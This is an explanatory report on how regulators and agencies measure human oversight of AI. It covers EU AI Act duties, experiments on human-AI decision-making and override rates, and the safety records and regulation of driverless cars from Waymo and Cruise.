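The act adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border work. If each checker independently caught 20% of false matches, the pair would catch 36%. They would probably catch fewer, because both checkers are likely to miss the same false matches.

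Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

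Neither article says what share of errors an overseer should catch. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist for companies, with questions such as whether more than one person oversees each case and how the company logs overrides. A company could answer both questions well even if its reviewers miss most errors.

### Green's objection and the case for a reviewer

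Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and thinks they can do harm because of two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice and override good advice. Second, the policies therefore make faulty tools look legitimate without fixing them. An agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who has the last word, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

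Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to give evidence that its proposed human oversight works, before adopting the tool. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. For a fraud detector, the evidence might be a trial in which caseworkers use the tool on old claims whose correct outcomes the agency already knows.

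There is also a good case for having people review individual decisions. A reviewer can stop a mistake before it hurts anyone, whereas an institution that studies quarterly figures finds out afterwards. A reviewer can also use facts the software never had, such as a letter explaining that a claimant's income was a one-off payment. Some of these facts are too unusual for anyone to have built into a model, which is why public agencies give their staff discretion.

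Green discusses some evidence that human oversight can work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline used a tool that scored the risk to each child, and a fault made some scores wrong. Staff were more likely to override the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

Allegheny's experience is compatible with Green's proposal, since it is the kind of evidence an agency could present. The disagreement is mainly about what to assume when an agency has no such evidence. Most oversight rules are based on the assumption that the reviewer helps, but the experiments give several reasons to doubt that.

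### What happens when people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, much as a reviewer does.

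The results are in units of Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
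|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better at their tasks with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. AI agents carried out most of the 2026 analysis and may have misread some papers, and only 171 of its 1,955 results address whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two. Still, two largely separate bodies of research had similar findings.

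In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). The averages don't show this large difference, which matters for oversight.

In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about 55% of the hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help, so for every 100 reviews, they spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they corrected. With the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

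These averages don't settle whether a particular agency should have reviewers. The results varied widely, and most of the experiments measured something like accuracy, not whether a decision was lawful or whether the person affected could get an explanation. An agency may reasonably accept slightly more errors if reviewers make lawful decisions and explanations more likely. But it should know that it is doing so, which requires measuring how the AI performs without reviewers.

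### Professionals advised by a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct for a bias they knew about. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done many sums or repaid a lot.

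About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored sex and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was biased, as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians.

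Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals ignored much of the advice, fair or not, which is nearly the opposite of the automation bias this result seems to show. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The advice still influenced their choices enough to pass on its bias. A high override rate would therefore not have shown that the professionals were removing discrimination.

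Interviews with some participants suggested one reason: they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it.

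### What an accuracy figure does to a reviewer

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested what happens when people learn how accurate an AI is. They had 1,994 online workers predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. The workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some got no information about the model's accuracy, while others learned that it had scored 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data.

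All participants saw the same predictions for the same 40 cases, but the model's stated accuracy affected how often they switched to its answer. Halfway through, a screen showed them that the model had been right in 80% of the cases so far, and the stated accuracy had less influence after that. In a second experiment, where the model was right in only 55% of the first half of the cases, the stated accuracy had hardly any effect afterwards.

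People gave weight to results from actual use as well as to the advertised figure, which is encouraging for anyone who wants overseers to have performance records. But they had seen only 20 cases. A model that gets 16 of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) describes people's reliance on such short records as potentially irrational.

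How researchers presented a model's accuracy also affected how much people trusted it. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a model's help. They trusted the model more when told its accuracy, even if it was only 50%. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers expressed the 50% as a number of correct answers out of a total.

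More basically, an overall accuracy figure can change how much a reviewer trusts the tool in general, but a reviewer who knows that the tool gets five files in 100 wrong still doesn't know which five. A *confidence score*, the model's estimate of how likely a particular output is to be correct, might help, but the evidence is mixed. Rechkemmer and Yin found that confidence scores changed how likely people thought a prediction was to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. They also cite an experiment in which people did trust a model more when it was more confident. Across the experiments in the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing confidence made no significant difference to performance. The scores can also mislead, since some models are overconfident.

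Newer experiments don't resolve this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid an average of $0.27 to use an AI tool after seeing it make one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. They responded sensibly to a worse record, but the bids don't measure whether they would have caught the next error. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies of different kinds of support. In one, seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. But on questions from the US law school admission test, explanations from a language model were the best support, both for following correct answers and for recovering from wrong ones.

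Performance data changes how much people rely on an AI system, usually in a sensible direction, but there is much less evidence that it helps them find the particular outputs that are wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes empirical work on oversight for consisting mostly of controlled studies of artificial tasks. None of the experiments above followed caseworkers who received regular reports on their tool's errors, which is the situation an agency would most want to know about.

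### Why an override rate says little

Agencies often measure oversight by counting overrides. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) lists NIST's suggested actions, which include keeping statistics on overrides, including how often they occur. *Statement 12*, part of the Australian government's guidance for agencies, also suggests counting human interventions, but warns that relying on a single metric could create false confidence.

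An example shows why the warning is needed. An AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers override 300 of them.

| | AI was wrong | AI was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers overrode | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Reviewers accepted | 400 | 9,300 | 9,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The reviewers corrected 100 of the AI's 500 errors (20%), but they also turned 200 correct decisions into wrong ones. That left 600 errors, 100 more than the AI would have made alone.

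Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and reviewers override 3% of the total. If they override 250 wrong decisions and 50 right ones, 300 errors remain. Another team with the same override rate could increase the number of errors by overriding more right decisions than wrong ones. An auditor who saw only the 3% could not tell which team had made things worse. A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 3% to 1%, the AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the files.

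The share of errors caught (here 100 / 500, or 20%) and the share of correct outputs reversed (here 200 / 9,500, or 2.1%) are more useful. They correspond closely to what *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) calls overreliance (failing to detect errors) and underreliance (needlessly correcting or doubting good outputs).

If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors caught and *r* the share of correct outputs reversed, then:

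error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.021, or 6%. Review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*r*, which means:

*c* / *r* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers improve on it only if they are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. The reviewers in the example were only 9.5 times as likely. The break-even ratio would be 4 if the AI were wrong 20% of the time, and 99 if it were wrong 1% of the time. More accurate tools are therefore harder for reviewers to improve on, which fits the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was better than the people.

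The formula gives every error equal weight, but an agency may not want to. If the 100 corrected errors were false accusations of fraud and the 200 new ones were small overpayments that went unnoticed, many people would think the review worthwhile. The agency would need to decide in advance how much weight to give each type of error.

### Measuring the reviewers

An agency filling in the table with real data has to estimate the missed errors from a sample. Whoever rechecks the sample should see neither the AI's output nor the first reviewer's decision.

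The agency might recheck all 300 overrides and a random 500 of the accepted decisions. With 400 errors among the 9,700 accepted decisions, the sample would contain about 21. The 95% confidence interval for all missed errors would run from about 270 to 610, so the agency could say that its reviewers caught between 14% and 27% of the AI's errors. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to rule out the claim that reviewers catch most of the errors.

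Planted test cases take less work because the agency already knows the right answers. It mixes some files with deliberately wrong AI outputs into the reviewers' ordinary work and counts how many they catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar practice, training that includes cases where the AI is known to be wrong. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, recommends validating human review like any other control, since automation bias, workload or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

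If reviewers caught 20 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 13% and 29%. That figure applies to real errors only if the planted ones are about as hard to spot. An agency will overestimate the rate if it plants obvious mistakes, or so many that reviewers become unusually suspicious. It also has to remove the planted files before anybody acts on them. Planted errors can't show how often reviewers override good outputs, so the agency would still need to recheck real overrides. Rewarding staff only for catching planted errors would encourage them to override everything doubtful.

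Data on review time can show that oversight is impossible, but it can't show that oversight is good. Reviewing 10,000 files at five minutes each takes 833 hours, so an agency that sets aside 200 hours allows only 72 seconds per file. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) reports that Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Overriding a decision usually takes longer than approving it, because the reviewer has to work out the right answer and may have to write down a reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore says that when employers measure how many cases reviewers finish, overriding should not harm the reviewers' careers.

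All of these measures are more informative when broken down by group. Green suggests tracking overrides for disparities, and Gaudeul and colleagues want someone to review the overrides for bias. For example, reviewers might catch half of the false accusations against one nationality but only a tenth of those against another. An agency would miss this if it checked only the AI for bias.

### Setting the amount of human involvement by performance

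An agency with these figures could use them to decide how much human involvement a system needs. *Metrics Driven Human Oversight Framework for AI Systems* (2026) proposes doing this for healthcare. The user grades metrics such as precision and recall as low, medium or high risk, and in the paper's example the worst grade becomes the system's overall risk level. A low-risk system runs by itself while people watch for anomalies. With a medium-risk system, people check the outputs as it works. With a high-risk system, a qualified person has final authority over decisions. The paper illustrates the framework with screening for diabetic eye disease but doesn't test it.

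The framework is appealing because a system could gain independence through a good record and lose it through a bad one. But it measures the AI's performance and assumes that people will make up for its weaknesses. A poor tool leaves reviewers more errors to correct, but the hotel reviews show that people can perform worse than a mediocre AI. Green's worry also applies, because it may be better to withdraw a tool that fails badly than to put someone in charge of it.

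Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 tasks. This may be because the second system's mistakes were easier to predict, so reviewers could concentrate on the tasks it was likely to get wrong.

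A better rule would compare people and the AI on each kind of case. If caseworkers are measurably better at judging self-employed claimants, whose incomes vary, they could decide those claims while the software handled simple claims with occasional spot checks. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives this some support. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, though the researchers warn that other differences between the experiments might explain the result. Only three of the 106 experiments in their 2024 analysis had assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

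### Trends that no single reviewer can see

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers of oversight beyond the review of single decisions. *Systemic oversight* means looking at results over days or weeks, for example to notice that a model is getting worse and needs retraining. *Compliance oversight* means enforcing laws and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders the retraining based on patients' reports.

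Performance data is most clearly useful for these two layers, because some problems don't appear in any single case. For example, 25 reviewers might each check 400 claims a month and catch 20% of the AI's errors. If the AI's error rate rises from 5% to 7%, a typical reviewer goes from catching four errors a month to catching five or six, which nobody would notice. The agency's monthly total goes from 100 to 140, an increase that would rarely happen by chance.

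The agency would still have to find out why. The AI may have got worse, or a training course may have made the reviewers more careful. Rechecking a random sample of the AI's outputs each month would distinguish between these explanations, because the result doesn't depend on how alert the reviewers are.

Unfair treatment of a group is also easier to see in combined results. A caseworker who wrongly investigates three women and two men in a month has no reason to suspect the software. Even combined results can include too few cases to show whether a group is being treated unfairly, as in Amsterdam's pilot.

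The people who look at trends need the power to act on them. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to prevent it. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same fault can correct each instance, but usually can't change the model or switch it off. A manager with the combined figures can do both, and can also find out whether the reviewers are adding more errors than they remove.

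## How regulators have used the safety records of driverless cars

Few AI systems leave as full a record as driverless cars. Their sensors record their surroundings, they drive where police officers and passers-by can see them, and both the federal government and California require the companies to file reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also take a company's cars off the road, as it did with Cruise in 2023. In 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways, even though Waymo's cars had a far better injury record than human drivers.

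### Federal crash reports

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, issued a Standing General Order on crash reporting. It requires the 106 companies it currently names to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before impact. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human driver, but companies must report fewer of those crashes.

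NHTSA relaxed the order with an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules for driverless cars. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leaves a vehicle needing a tow or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It reports less serious crashes monthly, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, its car was the only vehicle involved, or its car hit another vehicle. If another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and leaves a $600 dent, the company no longer has to report it. The number of reports could therefore have fallen after June 2025 even if the cars drove no better.

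The order did not change in 2026. In May, NHTSA asked for permission to keep collecting the data for three more years, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Commenters wanted NHTSA to add mileage, near misses and independent verification to the order. NHTSA declined, mainly because of the extra work for companies. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies.

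NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal record alone, because it doesn't include mileage. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential three items that outsiders would need to work out when a system fails: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions its maker designed it for, and the description of what happened.

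The record also depends on companies reporting honestly. Commenters including the crash-testing institute IIHS, Consumer Reports and two state transport departments raised concerns about the public data, including how anyone could verify that it was accurate and complete. NHTSA replied that it checks for missing crashes using police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. This should work well for a crash that injures someone in a city, but less well for a minor one that nobody outside the company noticed.

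### Why California stopped counting disengagements

California used to require companies testing driverless cars to report every *disengagement*, meaning each time a car left autonomous mode, usually because the safety driver took over. Miles per disengagement looked like a simple measure of progress. In the last year of the old system, test cars covered more than 9 million miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

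Miles per disengagement was a misleading measure because it counted routine events as well as failures. A safety driver might take over because the software was about to hit something, or because the shift had ended. The figure also depended on where a company tested. One company might average 20,000 miles per disengagement on quiet suburban roads while another with better software averaged 2,000 in a crowded city centre. A company could also improve its figure by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make its tests more dangerous.

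The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights". Companies had made the same argument when they opposed plans to expand the reports. They were right about the metric, but they also had an interest in reporting less. In response to such comments, the DMV dropped a proposal to make companies applying for a driverless testing permit explain the cause of every hard-braking event.

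On 28 April 2026, California approved rules that replaced disengagements with four other measures. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines these measures for test cars as follows:

| Measure | What the company reports | Type of testing |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a safety driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably | With a safety driver |
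| Immobilisations | Each time a car stopped in a traffic lane and a person had to drive or retrieve it | Driverless |
| Hard braking | Each time a car slowed by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Both |
| Miles travelled | The miles each car drove in autonomous mode | Both |

The mileage provides the denominator that the federal record lacks. If a company reports 12 immobilisations over 400,000 driverless miles, its rate is 3 per 100,000 miles, and the DMV can follow that rate from month to month. Reports of immobilisations must also state how long the car was stuck, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on a railway line. A car that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes may do more harm than several that stop briefly in empty streets.

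If a car on a 45 mph road brakes at 6 metres per second squared for one second, slowing to about 32 mph, the company must report it. The company need not report equally hard braking on a street with a 25 mph limit. The DMV set the threshold to exclude harmless manoeuvres and focus on faster roads, where sudden braking is more likely to cause a collision. Hard braking above the threshold can still be good driving, as when a car brakes for a child, or bad driving, as when it brakes for nothing and risks being hit from behind. Companies must therefore report what kind of object, if any, the system detected.

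Companies still have some discretion over what counts as a system failure. If a safety driver grabs the wheel as the car drifts towards a cyclist, the company has to decide whether a malfunction caused the drift or the driver was just being careful. But the rules require the company to report a failure even if its simulations suggest that no crash would have followed.

Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", Inside Global Tech reports. The company must send the notice to the DMV, usually within 72 hours. Unlike the four measures, this record starts with someone outside the company.

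It is too early to tell how well the new measures work. Companies did not have to start reporting them until 120 days after the rules took effect, so there are only a few months of data.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, or about 180 crashes instead of 1,020. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault.

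The human figure, or benchmark, is an estimate that Waymo's researchers build in several steps:

1. They take police crash records and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas.
3. They raise the injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.
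4. They count the vehicles in each crash. A collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, while a collision between a human driver and a Waymo usually involves only one Waymo. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo then compares this benchmark with its own crash reports to NHTSA, so it both supplies the data and does the calculation. However, peer-reviewed journals have published its method, and it releases the data so that others can repeat the work. David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, praised Waymo for making details of its crashes and mileage public, but he did not comment in that statement on whether the 82% figure is right.

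Checks suggest that the finding does not depend on any one choice. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate falls to about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage falls to 74%. Waymo does not apply this correction to crashes in which an airbag went off, and it still finds a reduction of 82% in those crashes.

The mix of cities also affects the comparison. Waymo's injury crash rate is fairly similar across cities, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Without San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%. These choices change Waymo's advantage by roughly ten percentage points, but it remains large.

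The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars without modern safety features. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car might want a different benchmark. Waymo says that nobody has good enough mileage data to calculate crash rates for sober drivers or for taxis. For newer cars, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, part of Waymo's work with the insurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general.

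Waymo's comparison also leaves out some crashes that its cars may have helped to cause. If a Waymo stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the Waymo can count as involved under NHTSA's definition. Waymo excludes such crashes because untouched vehicles are not included in police data. This makes the comparison fairer, but the 82% therefore does not reflect any tendency of driverless cars to cause collisions between other vehicles.

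Waymo also combines the results of all its software versions. This gives it a larger sample, but the figure is a weaker measure of the version now on the road. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few miles on freeways for a reliable result.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, about three instead of 58. With so few crashes, chance has a larger effect on the percentage, but the 95% confidence interval still implies a reduction of at least about 85%.

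Deaths are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be approximately:

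e^(−1.09*n* / 100,000,000)

As with the rule of three, setting this chance at 5% gives the distance needed for 95% confidence:

*n* = ln(20) × 100,000,000 / 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 578 million.

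Waymo's cars have now driven close to 275 million miles, but Waymo has not passed this test. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death still counts because the national death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. That rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it covers freeways and country roads as well as city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant finding on deaths, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, has long said the same.

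A fleet can also fail the test even if it is much safer than human drivers. At half the human death rate, it would have an average of 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and only a 22% chance of having none. A regulator that refused to allow driverless cars until they passed would therefore probably keep such a fleet off the road. In practice, regulators have to judge from more common events, such as injuries and airbag deployments, and assume that cars with fewer of these will also kill fewer people. That assumption is reasonable if the same kinds of driving error cause both minor and fatal crashes, but a driverless car could have a rare fault that seldom causes minor injuries but is deadly when it occurs.

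### Cruise's misleading account of a crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned about the dragging only later, from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had intended to show regulators the whole video but that a poor internet connection probably interfered in some meetings. Staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it aloud.

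On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing. It cited both the safety of the cars and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise had also omitted the dragging from its early reports under the Standing General Order. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and later paid a criminal fine of $500,000 after admitting to filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

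The DMV had tried a milder measure in August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. It asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. A partial limit made less sense after October, because the DMV would have had to trust Cruise's account of where its cars were safe in order to let them keep operating in some places or at some hours. Much of the evidence about a driverless fleet comes from its operator, so one serious omission casts doubt on the rest of that evidence.

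California's testing rules require companies to store sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision and to keep it for three years. The required data would not have shown the dragging, which happened after the impact. The DMV can request other information about a collision, but a request is much less useful if the company has not kept the footage.

### Why Waymo had to leave California's freeways

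The DMV's stated reasons for restricting Waymo concerned how its cars drove. On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company suspended its freeway rides, filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incidents, and resumed the service later in the year. The DMV had also imposed restrictions and required corrections.

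The corrections did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that a spokesperson said the "recurring incursions" into places where people were working posed an imminent hazard.

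Waymo said that the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury and called the episodes "largely isolated". The DMV could act without an injury because California's rules define an imminent hazard as a condition in which a severe injury is substantially likely unless the regulator acts before it can finish investigating. As evidence, the DMV cited a series of similar incidents that continued after Waymo had tried to fix the fault.

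The standard metrics might not have recorded this series. The federal order does not require a report when a car drives through a closed work zone without hitting anything, and NHTSA had declined that spring to add near misses. A car that keeps moving does not count as immobilised, and it may or may not brake hard enough to meet California's threshold. A police notice could record the violation, but only if an officer saw it.

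Waymo's 82% figure also did not show whether its cars were safe on freeways, because the comparison excluded freeways. Even if Waymo had included them, the average could have hidden a serious danger to construction workers. Suppose that one mile in every 10,000 ran through a work zone, and that Waymo's injury crash rate there was 50 times the human benchmark. Over 271.3 million miles, this would add about five crashes to the 180 or so already counted. Waymo's overall advantage would fall from 82.1% to about 81.7%, which still rounds to 82%.

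There is a reasonable safety argument against the restriction. Passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may travel with a human driver instead, and on city streets human drivers have many more injury crashes than Waymo's cars. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying driverless cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. But nobody has shown that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, and work zones put people on foot close to fast-moving cars. The argument would have been much stronger against a ban on all of Waymo's driverless cars, because there is good evidence that they reduce injuries on city streets.

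The DMV could have taken a milder step, since the April rules let it impose targeted limits on fleet size, location, speed and operation in bad weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For test permits, it can also restrict hours or road types, or require a person in the car. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a test permit, but must act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can demand a hearing.

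These powers make it easier for a regulator to act early. A regulator that can only suspend a company completely or leave it alone may hesitate to act when a service with a good overall record has a fault that affects a small part of its driving. The DMV could remove Waymo's driverless cars from only the roads where the fault had appeared. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the order covers both commercial service and driverless testing. Rides on city streets continue. Waymo also chose to suspend driverless freeway rides in the other states where it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had the service, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

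Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. Potter reports that the agency has given no timeline. The DMV has also not said publicly how many successful trips through work zones would be enough. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 passes without an incursion to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed work zones.

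Waymo can collect some of this evidence now, because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It would have to use the corrected software throughout and examine every case in which a specialist took over near a work zone, since the car might otherwise have driven into the zone.

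## How a regulator can turn performance data into a compliance decision

California's DMV has no published pass mark. Many AI laws also require companies to keep records and perform well without specifying how well, so a regulator with a complete and accurate record may still be unable to tell whether a company has broken the law. Someone first has to choose a numerical threshold, a test for whether the data meet it, and a rule for inconclusive results.

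### Duties without numbers

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, one of three articles that deal with performance data from high-risk systems, requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their life. The logs must help people notice when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. For remote identification systems, the article lists what the logs must contain at a minimum: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. It has no such list for other systems, so the provider of a hiring tool must decide whether to log which version of the model scored each applicant. An auditor would need this record to tell which version made the errors.

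Article 15 requires a system to maintain "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout its life. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. But the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 15* does not define "appropriate". The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and meanwhile the provider chooses both the metric and the figure. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also find shortcomings in the article's rules on robustness and cybersecurity in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

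The European Commission's *Article 72*, on post-market monitoring, requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance, and to use it to evaluate whether the system still complies. The provider is therefore the first to assess its own compliance. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data from police forces, so the provider of a police tool may know little about the tool's errors in real investigations. None of the three articles sets a limit on how far accuracy can fall before a system stops complying.

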